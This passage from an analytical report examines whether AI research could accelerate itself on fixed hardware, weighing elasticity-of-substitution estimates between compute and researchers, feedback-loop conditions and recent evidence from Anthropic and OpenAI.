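How much a company can gain by adding researchers without adding chips depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. A larger team might choose its experiments carefully enough to need only a few, or its members might just wait longer for chips. AI systems that do research would let a company add the equivalent of thousands of researchers within weeks, long before it could open another data centre. Running those systems also takes chips, but it is easier to ignore that at first.

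### A formula for substitution

Economists describe this kind of problem with a constant-elasticity production function, which treats output as a type of average of the inputs. In an ordinary average, plenty of one input makes up for a lack of the other. Other types of average give more influence to the smaller input, and in the most extreme type only the smaller input counts. For AI research, the function is

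*Y* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where *Y* is the pace at which AI methods improve, *K* is the compute available for research, *L* is cognitive labour and α is the weight on compute. The number ρ sets the type of average. Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which has a practical meaning. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that keeps its costs as low as possible will use σ% more compute per researcher.

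When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and adding labour can raise the pace without limit. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of compute limits the pace however much labour is added. When σ is exactly 1, ρ is 0 and the formula becomes *K*^α × *L*^(1−α), so adding labour can again raise the pace without limit.

Suppose compute and labour have equal weights, today's amount of each is set to 1, and compute stays fixed. If ρ is −0.2 and labour increases tenfold, *L*^ρ is 10^−0.2, or 0.63. The average of 1 and 0.63 is about 0.82, and raising that to the power of −5 gives a pace about 2.8 times today's. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

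| σ | ρ | Ten times the labour | A thousand times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3× | 266× | no ceiling |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2× | 32× | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4× | 5× | 6× |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |

The bottom row applies Amdahl's law to a project that spends half its time waiting for experiments. The values in the rows are close together at ten times the labour but far apart at a thousand times, so a company could learn little about the effect of a huge increase in labour from its experience with a modest one.

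Even a low ceiling on the speedup from adding researchers would allow very fast progress for a while. By one common estimate, algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold a year. At six times that pace, six years of growth would happen in one, and efficiency would rise about 730-fold, if good ideas did not become harder to find.

### Evidence from factories

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) argued that a software intelligence explosion would soon stall, although nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research at the time. Epoch AI thought such an explosion was about as likely as not if research needed only effort, but research also needs data from experiments. Of the kinds of software Epoch AI had studied, AI had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest improvement in methods, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests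 that experiments matter, though the two could also have grown together because investors were paying for more of everything.

To judge how much scarce computing power matters, Epoch AI borrowed a figure from manufacturing. In 2014, the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another, at 0.7 between labour and capital (machines and buildings) in American factories. Epoch AI concluded that with a value like this, a software-driven acceleration would fade before AI methods became even ten times as efficient.

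With equal weights, a σ of 0.7 puts the ceiling at about five times today's pace. The tenfold limit on efficiency doesn't follow from the formula alone, because it also depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of labour markets in developing countries, reports that a later version of Oberfield and Raval's work puts σ at 0.5–0.7 for the United States. That range would put the ceiling between two and five times today's pace, but the study cautions that the estimates describe traditional capital, not AI.

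Epoch AI also pointed out that programmers had been automating parts of research for decades, with software libraries and more recently with language models, without dramatically speeding up science. It made this observation before AI agents wrote most of the code at companies like Anthropic. Epoch AI called all this evidence low-quality and accepted that σ in AI research might be 1 or higher. It argued only that an explosion should not be the default expectation.

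### Why AI research may differ from a factory

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, replied in 2025 to this argument, which put economists' estimates of ρ between −1.2 and −0.15. Those values would set the ceiling at about 2 to 100 times today's pace. Davidson gave several reasons to expect a higher ρ, and so a weaker bottleneck, in AI research.

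σ seems to rise with time. A factory that hires more workers without buying machines can't do much with them in the first year, but over decades companies redesign their production around whatever is plentiful. Over long periods, economies behave roughly as if ρ were 0. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of decades. In principle, enough of them could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and need no chips for experiments, though he offers this only as a toy example.

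The weak point in this reply is how quickly a laboratory could reorganise. Before it can rely on small experiments, it must train large models to learn which small-scale results hold for them, and thinking faster would not shorten those training runs.

Davidson also objects that the formula is being applied far outside the range of its data. Studies of factories typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, while an intelligence explosion would involve changes of a thousandfold or more. This is a good reason to distrust the ceilings in the table, but they could be too high as easily as too low.

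The factory studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. The eight AI researchers mentioned earlier guessed that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one. That would exceed the fivefold limit implied by a σ of 0.7, even though the improvement is within the normal human range. So either their guesses are too high or factories are a bad guide to research.

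Davidson thinks a ceiling below ten is implausible, and one below thirty somewhat implausible. After talking to AI researchers, he lists things that unlimited cognitive labour could do, such as stopping bad experiments early, making every piece of software efficient and designing much better tests. A washing-machine factory has few comparable opportunities. But nobody has measured what the savings in AI research would add up to, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply believe the ceiling is low.

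There may also be several routes to better AI, and researchers could follow whichever needs the least compute. For example, a company might improve the software tools around a model or have the model generate better training data. A shortage of compute would then stop progress only if it affected every route.

Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which he defines as effective compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. He thinks the exact value of ρ within his range hardly matters until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But in the table, a thousand times the labour makes the pace 32 times today's if ρ is 0 and 10 times if ρ is −0.2, which suggests that the exact value matters sooner.

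### Which input is scarce now?

All these ceilings give labour and compute equal weight, which assumes that the two are equally scarce today. A hypothetical company might have all of OpenAI's chips but only one researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than normal. If its managers used equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, they would conclude that extra staff could make the company at most six times as fast. They would be badly wrong, because OpenAI has the same chips and works far more than six times as fast. The hypothetical company is so short of labour that compute should get almost no weight. With a weight of 1% on compute, the ceiling would be 100,000 times its current speed.

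Real AI companies seem closer to the opposite situation. In this formula, the weight on compute is the percentage by which the pace rises when compute rises by 1%. If a company spends its money well, the weight also equals compute's share of its research budget. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates the weight from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, making compute's share 59%. After adjusting for things like stock given to staff and a wider definition of research, Ho and Whitfill reached about 75% and took two-thirds as their central figure.

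One researcher's guess is consistent with this. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who thought the programme might be five times as fast with ten times the compute. If ρ is 0, that implies a weight of 0.7 on compute.

If compute has two-thirds of the weight instead of half, the ceiling falls from 32 to less than 8 at a ρ of −0.2, and from 6 to less than 3 at −0.4. Even with no ceiling, a thousand times the labour would raise the pace tenfold instead of 32-fold. The weights therefore matter about as much as σ, although the debate has mostly been about σ.

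History gives a reason to doubt that σ is far below 1. Compute has grown much faster than staff at the leading companies. If the two were strong complements, these companies would by now have little use for more chips. Yet they spend most of their research money on compute and still can't get enough of it. Either labour and compute replace each other fairly well, or research depends on something that has not become more plentiful along with chips. That could be experiments on very large models, since each experiment takes more compute as the models grow.

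### What AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, were the first to try to estimate σ from AI companies themselves. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing became cheaper compared with wages.

Suppose wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute. If σ is 1, companies will use ten times as much compute per employee, and each one's share of the budget will stay the same. If σ is 0.7, they will use only five times as much, and compute's share will fall. If σ is 0, they will not change the mix, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute.

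The data cover 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from the data company PitchBook, which does not separate researchers from other employees. DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements gave reliable wages for some years, and Whitfill and Wu filled in the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and visa records. They measured the price of compute by the rental price of the chips each company was probably using.

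They then estimated σ using two models. In the compute model, research needs labour and compute, and σ was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. In the experiments model, research needs labour and near-frontier experiments, meaning tests on a scale close to that of the company's largest models, and σ was −0.10. σ cannot be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and experiments near-perfect complements.

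These two answers lead to very different forecasts. With the compute model's value of σ and equal weights, a thousand times the labour would raise the pace about 330-fold. If σ is zero, extra labour would not raise the pace unless the company could also run more large experiments.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways.

| Data or method | σ in the compute model | σ in the experiments model |
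|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to predict company wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The paper describes the results as similar in every case, but 0.89 is below 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements. At that value, compute and researchers would be weak complements rather than strong substitutes. If the two had equal weights, adding researchers without adding compute could raise research output at most about 325-fold. The margin of error includes 1, so there may be no such limit. It is also unclear how to price compute, because better algorithms get more research out of the same chip-hour. If companies were responding to a much larger fall in price than rental rates show, the growth in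 their purchases is weaker evidence that compute can replace people.

The method also assumes that companies could buy as much compute as they wanted at the going price. When chips are rationed, as they were in 2026, a company's purchases depend partly on how much its suppliers can deliver.

### Why one added variable reverses the answer

The experiments model adds only one variable, the amount of compute a company uses to train its models. Adding it reverses the answer because compute became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth while the largest training run grows a hundredfold. An experiment that uses 1% as much compute as the largest run will then cost ten times as much as before. A company that buys far more compute per employee may therefore be running no more large experiments than before and paying more for each. It would do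 this if it had no substitute for those experiments, even though it seems to be replacing people with cheap chips.

Whitfill and Wu do not favour either model in the paper. The compute model is based on better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute should not have changed the estimate so much.

The experiments model has a more basic problem. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for research. The news site The Information had reported that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024, so Whitfill and Wu assumed this ratio for every company in every year. They define the number of near-frontier experiments as research compute divided by training compute, apart from a constant, so their assumption makes that number the same for every company in every year.

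This assumption also means that research compute per employee is a third of training compute divided by the number of employees. Once the calculation takes account of training compute, only the number of employees is left to explain. The estimate of −0.10 therefore shows that, for a given amount of training compute, companies employed about as many people whether wages were high or low relative to chip prices. It is a finding about hiring and provides no independent information about experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn in a footnote that the assumption could make the estimate badly wrong.

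### Testing the one-to-three ratio

The ratio is doubtful even for OpenAI in 2024. The $1 billion for research was a cost spread over several years, and Epoch AI guesses that actual spending that year was $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separated research from the $3 billion it called training. If final training runs cost about $500 million, as Epoch AI estimates, most of the training money also went on experiments and other development.

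The ratio is very different if training compute means only the final runs, as it does in most public data on models. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that OpenAI spent about $9 on other research compute for every $1 on final runs, compared with about $7 at Z.ai and $3.50 at MiniMax. The gap between other research compute and final runs is smaller when measured in arithmetic operations, because chips perform fewer operations per hour in experiments than in final runs.

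An error of the same size in every year would not affect the estimate of σ, because the calculation depends only on how the inputs change. The calculation also allows for lasting differences between companies. But the estimate will be wrong if the ratio of development compute to final training compute changes over time, and recent evidence suggests that it can change quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while the final run for its main model shrank. Between the two generations of Olmo mentioned earlier, the ratio rose from about one to one to more than four to one.

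Those changes suggest that the number of large experiments per final run has recently risen. Davidson believes it fell over the previous decade, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If the ratio of research to training compute fell between 2014 and 2024, companies' research compute grew more slowly than Whitfill and Wu assumed, so both of their estimates of σ are probably too high. Both are probably too low if the ratio rose.

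Therefore, neither 2.58 nor −0.10 is a sound basis for a forecast. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which describes the pair's earlier findings as inconclusive.

### Can small experiments stand in for large ones?

Better data on spending would not show which experiments researchers need. Suppose a company has enough compute to train 100 trial models a year, each using 1% of the total. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, it can train either 100 better models with the same compute for each, or 200 models as good as the old ones. Davidson argues that research needs experiments, not compute as such, so better algorithms would increase both inputs to research, AI labour and experiments.

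That works only if researchers can still learn what they need to know about the company's newest models from the 200 that take less computing power. Sceptics say they can't, and that the number of useful experiments stays at 100 however good the algorithms become. Whether the sceptics are right depends on how well results carry over from one scale to another. The LinMix team could train thousands of its smallest models with the computing power needed for one of its largest, but this helps only if the small models' results also hold for large ones. The Claude agents' project on AI safety showed that they don't always hold.

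Whitfill and Wu include this saving in their model. If researchers can learn about a large model from tests at a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments with the same computing power. A fixed saving raises today's pace of research but does not change whether labour and experiments are complements, so the bottleneck remains. To overcome it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large models' results from small tests, so that the saving grew as labour did.

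Davidson uses history to argue against the sceptics. If near-frontier experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed as their number fell over ten years, but it did not. This is good evidence against a σ of zero, but weaker evidence against a value like 0.5, since the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same years and could have made up for some of the lost experiments.

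The argument also assumes that the progress came from research rather than from growth in compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that the two rose together, so researchers may have credited better methods with gains that only more compute made possible. For example, the transformer is much better than earlier designs when training compute is high but only a little better when it is low, so a team limited to small experiments might have tried it and abandoned it.

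Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and others that pretraining methods improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. In an extreme case they consider, better algorithms help only up to the level of compute available to use them, so progress on a fixed stock of chips would eventually stop, however many researchers a company had. But the difference between small and large models may instead have arisen because researchers expected compute to keep growing and so looked for methods that suit large models. If compute stopped growing, they might look for and find methods that work well at the size they had.

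### Experiments that could settle it

More theory is unlikely to resolve this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, notes that experiment compute might be a strong complement to labour but leaves a full treatment to future research. Company records are also limited as evidence, because managers tend to give more chips to the teams and projects they consider most promising. If those teams then make more progress, it is hard to tell whether the chips were the reason.

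Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers compute budgets of randomly chosen sizes and measuring how much each improves AI methods. They also suggest directly testing how well methods that succeed in small training runs work in large ones. If most carry over, a shortage of compute may matter less than the sceptics expect. A third set of experiments would distinguish gains due to better training data from those due to better algorithms.

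Randomly assigning compute budgets to teams would show how much compute matters, but not how well labour can replace it. To measure that, Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying both compute and labour between teams. They expect this to be expensive, and propose varying AI labour instead of human labour as a cheaper version. The cheapest version is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

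Managers' answers to the third question show whether the gains from doubling researchers and doubling compute multiply. If σ is 1, the gain from doubling both inputs equals the product of the two separate gains. If doubling both achieves more than that, the inputs are complements, and if it achieves less, they are substitutes.

Doubling the number of researchers is too small a change to reveal much about ρ. With equal weights, it would raise the pace 1.41-fold if ρ were 0 and 1.38-fold if ρ were −0.4. No manager can estimate the pace accurately enough to tell these apart, yet adding researchers could raise it without limit if ρ were 0 and at most about sixfold if ρ were −0.4. The gap is wider for larger increases. Ten times the researchers would raise the pace 3.2-fold if ρ were 0 and 2.4-fold if it were −0.4, and a hundred times would raise it 10-fold and 4-fold.

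A useful trial therefore needs very large differences between teams. A company couldn't hire a hundred times as many people for one team as for another, but it could give one team a hundred times as many AI agents. The agents would have to be good enough at research to count as labour, and the trial would measure the bottleneck only for the kinds of work they can do. They would also need chips to run on, which the company would have to keep separate from the chips for experiments.

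The results would also need checking at full scale. Ho and Whitfill note that testing whether a method works in the largest training runs takes as much compute as such a run, so very few organisations could do it. A company would have to use some of its scarcest chips on these tests to measure its need for more computing power.

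## Can AI keep speeding up its own improvement on fixed hardware?

A company that gets no new chips can still find better training methods. Better methods give it a better model, which can do more of the research that leads to the next improvement. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up only if the models' research output grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

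Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with invented numbers in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their example, AI does all of a company's research on a fixed stock of chips. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Doubling the software's efficiency takes two papers, so it takes two months. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they will need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four AI researchers will need four and a half months. Efficiency keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

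If the number of papers needed for each doubling rises by only half each time, from two to three to four and a half, the doublings take two months, then one and a half, then just over one. By this arithmetic, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. But there must be a limit to what a given set of chips can do, and nobody knows how far away it is.

Progress speeds up if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the last, and slows down if it takes more. Even when progress is slowing down, it can still be fast for a while. If the first doubling took a month and each later one took 35% longer than the one before, efficiency would still improve about 30-fold in ten months.

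### The condition for acceleration

People still do much of AI companies' research, so a better model adds less to it than in this example. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that also covers such companies. With no growth in staff or chips, progress keeps accelerating if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. It already allows for ideas becoming harder to find. In Jones's formula, given earlier, it equals λ/β. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.

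They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across past models, 1% more training compute goes with about 0.065 extra points. They assume a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, which gives the last term a value of 6.5. Tripling efficiency would then add about 7 points.

The remaining term is the increase in research effort from one extra ECI point. This increase must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the product to exceed 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research more than about 15% more productive.

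The actual increase seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear speed-up at the start of that period, and they use the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported as the figure for the end. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The uplift would have had to be nearly twelvefold to reach the threshold.

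At 9% a point, a company's progress would slow if its chips and staff stayed fixed. Tripling its efficiency would raise its research effort about 1.9-fold, but the next tripling would take three times as much research and therefore, if λ is 1, about 1.6 times as long.

The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising. If, for example, the uplift had risen from two to four over the last four of the 16 points, each of those points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold.

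### Which numbers are guesses

The threefold growth in efficiency comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers models released between 2012 and 2023. It estimates that the training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a margin of error from 4.5 months (roughly sixfold progress a year) to 14.3 months (less than twofold).

The growth of research inputs is also partly a guess. Staff and chips have each grown about threefold a year, but nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on each input. The calculation also leaves out the inference compute that companies use for research. This compute has recently grown very fast at OpenAI, and counting it would lower the estimated return to research.

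The estimate of how much research effort grows with AI capability has the weakest support. The fourfold uplift is the staff's own estimate and probably too high. It comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from Claude Opus 4.8. It also measures how much more work people get done, not how much faster research goes. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that speeding up engineering 1.6-fold speeds up overall AI progress only 1.15- to 1.2-fold, because engineering is a small part of what progress needs.

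The table shows how much the result depends on these inputs. The last column is the product of the three terms of the condition, so a value above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration.

| Change to the calculation | Return to research | Increase needed per ECI point | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 15% | 0.6 |
| Methods improve tenfold a year | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |
| Research inputs grow fivefold a year | 0.7 | 23% | 0.4 |
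| The fourfold uplift speeds up research only 1.6-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 0.2 |

If tenfold, the highest of the published estimates given earlier, is right, the condition may already have been met. The 1.6-fold figure comes from a fourfold uplift when researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments. The calibration is therefore too uncertain to rule out acceleration today, although most known errors in the uplift figure make the loop look stronger than it is.

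Spending offers another way to estimate how much a rise in capability increases research effort. A company can get more research from AI by running more copies of a model or by using a better one. Estimates from 2023 imply that one extra ECI point is worth about 15–30% more copies. If running AI researchers took half of a company's research budget, an extra point would raise its total research effort by about half as much, or 7.5–15%. With a return to research of 1, running AI researchers would therefore have to take at least half of the research budget before the feedback loop was strong enough for AI to keep speeding up its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues think the share is still low, but it could grow quickly as companies give more work to agents.

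### Better models and cheaper copies

These calculations treat a better model as equivalent to a larger number of weaker ones. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, objects to this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The usual formula implies, implausibly, that a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

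Tadepalli's model separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. If only efficiency improved, AI would finish its tasks almost at once, and research could then go only as fast as people did the rest. If only capability improved, the same chips would have to be shared among more and more tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both to improve quickly, and the slower of the two determines the pace.

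Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency, which together imply that it improved about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so each doubling of research made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, a return of 1.07. This is barely above the dividing line of 1.

The model measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. Given how task lengths vary in METR's tests, each doubling would let AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting return is 3.45, well above 1.

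Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from the ranges in published evidence. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are noisy and describe past AI development. A firmer result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws. The speed of efficiency improvements was also the largest source of uncertainty.

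The model's capability return may be too high, because a task can be hard for reasons other than its length. Kirgis and colleagues' agents, for example, failed because they gave up on good ideas too early. If most of the remaining work needs that kind of judgement, people's share of it could shrink much more slowly than the time horizon suggests. However, the model includes little of the benefit of AI becoming a better researcher than any person, since it counts this only as an increase in efficiency.

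The only compute in Tadepalli's model is inference compute for AI researchers. It therefore tests whether AI can replace human thinking fast enough, but not whether a company with fixed hardware would run out of compute for experiments or training.

### Improvements that need larger models

If a company's hardware stops growing, its training compute will eventually stop growing too. Its methods could then improve more slowly, because some methods help large models much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of past progress came from such methods.

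Researchers removed well-known improvements from a small transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested that came after the LSTM, an older kind of network, made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Earlier research had estimated a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023.

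They then trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes. LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as transformers to reach a fairly low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They extrapolated this trend to the amount of compute used by typical notable models in 2023.

| Change between 2012 and 2023 | Estimated gain in efficiency at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
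| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| Other changes, which help small and large models equally | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The first two changes account for most of the gain, and both help more at larger scale. A team limited to very small models would have gained only about 20-fold over the same years.

This makes the usual measure of progress misleading. If companies kept using the same kind of transformer but trained ever larger ones, their efficiency compared with an LSTM would rise by about 63% a year on Gundlach and colleagues' figures, even though nobody had invented anything new and their efficiency compared with an ordinary transformer stayed the same. Some of the threefold yearly progress in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration may therefore come from growing compute. At the 1.5-fold rate they quote for small models, each ECI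 point would have to raise research effort by about 42%.

The evidence for this is limited. The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the results for 2023 rest on a very long extrapolation. The study also ends before reasoning models appeared, which developers train to work through problems step by step, and it did not test the effect of better training data.

Data may matter a great deal to training efficiency. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Their largest models used 10¹⁹ operations of training compute. At that size, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9-fold a year with no growth in training compute. Each ECI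 point would then have to raise research effort by about 27%, which is still much more than Cunningham and colleagues estimate it does.

Fixed hardware also limits gains from data, because having models write training text takes compute. But a hardware limit might lead researchers to look for methods that suit smaller models, so past progress at small scale may be a poor guide to future progress.

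Eth and Davidson lower their own estimate for similar reasons. They count how many times software doubles in efficiency each time the total research done on it doubles. Past estimates include 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method) and 1.4 for image recognition. After allowing for post-training and new abilities, they guess that the figure for AI is between 1 and 4. But computers were getting faster during the years these estimates cover, so they reduce the range to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. A value above 1 would mean that progress accelerates once AI does all the research, so their range leaves open whether it would.

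### Waiting for the next model

Each new model still takes weeks or months to train, however fast AI researchers work. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it, because better methods can also shorten training runs.

If training takes two months and methods become 30 times as efficient, a company could cut the run to about 20 days and still train a model with ten times the effective compute. If the first run took 60 days and each later run were a fifth shorter than the one before, any number of runs would fit into 300 days.

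Shorter runs reduce the gain from each new model, because the same chips perform fewer operations in less time. With Cunningham and colleagues' value of 6.5, a 30-fold increase in effective compute would add about 22 ECI points, while the tenfold increase from a shorter run would add about 15, roughly a third less.

A company can also improve a model without training it from scratch. Eth and Davidson suggest better instructions, better software tools around the model, short rounds of post-training and changes to parts of an existing model. Post-training is much quicker than pretraining, as Olmo 3's schedule showed, but it is unclear how many times a company could improve the same base model this way before the gains ran out.

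Training may already take less time than the three-month figure suggests. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the usual 40% of that rate, all the chips at Colossus 2 could together do 10²⁶ operations in under three days.

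A company is unlikely to give a whole site to one run, and chips become harder to coordinate as their number grows. But at this size, how long a run takes depends largely on how many chips the company is willing to take from customers and experiments.

### Temporary spurts

Even if AI progress meets the condition for acceleration, it may not do so for long. AI is likely to improve some parts of model development much faster than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause temporary "growth spurts".

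Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. By Amdahl's law, making that step ten times as efficient would make the whole process 1.8 times as efficient, but no further improvement to it could raise the total gain above a factor of 2. Progress would speed up at first and then stall until AI could improve the other step too.

A spurt can also end because a method is close to its limit. If a program already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed, AI can at most double the program's speed. In Anthropic's test, AI sped up slow code 52-fold, but nobody can repeat a gain of that size on the same code.

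Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making finished models run faster. This could create a second feedback loop, because if models need less computing power, the same chips can run more AI systems doing research. Together with the main loop, this could sustain an acceleration that neither loop could alone.

So far, the second loop looks weak. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors' time cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and the returns to spending on people diminished much more slowly than for agents. This suggests extra copies of an agent soon add little, though the agents' results come from a single run and newer models may do better.

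The acceleration could also be confined to AI research. A model only needs to get better at improving AI for the loop to continue, so it could improve quickly at coding and optimisation but slowly at work that is harder to check. Its methods might then improve much faster than its usefulness to most customers.

### Recent evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have recently published evidence that much of their progress comes from better software. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. The largest training run known in 2025 used about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than a quarter of that, including some that were more capable than any earlier model. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that many used far less than 10²⁶, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*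 (2026), a Chinese news report.

This is strong evidence that models can improve without larger final training runs. It is much weaker evidence that they can improve without more chips, because Anthropic's experiment compute was growing quickly. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million hours on H100s and cost about $160 million at the March 2026 rental price. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026, enough to pay for about sixty such runs. The better methods could therefore have come from better researchers, more experiments or both. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

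The evidence from OpenAI concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses these figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about seven times as fast after that, by about 0.156 a year.

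This is surprising because, under standard scaling laws, each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in compute, so progress should slow if compute grows steadily. A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks more efficient use of compute is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

More training compute could also explain part of the change. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, so its slow progress in 2025 may partly reflect a decision to use its chips elsewhere. If it then returned to larger runs, the loss would have fallen faster even without better methods. Its total stock of chips was also growing quickly. The loss figures alone cannot separate better software from more training compute, or show how many experiments OpenAI ran. Kaplan's evidence is more useful because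 it at least shows that very large final runs were not necessary.

The sevenfold change also does not mean that capabilities improved seven times as fast, because pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns in post-training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Newer models still scored higher on the ECI, and their scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall, so a good deal of progress does not appear in the loss.

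Capabilities do seem to have accelerated by other measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and attributed it to reasoning models. But a single important new method can speed up progress for a time even if AI had no part in inventing it.

A company could separate these explanations better by training a new model with the same amount of compute every few months. Any improvement would then come from better methods or data. The company would also have to publish how much compute it used for experiments between training runs. If the improvements kept getting larger while experiment compute stayed the same, that would be much stronger evidence that AI can speed up its own progress on fixed hardware.

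## What has AI assistance done to the pace of research at Anthropic?

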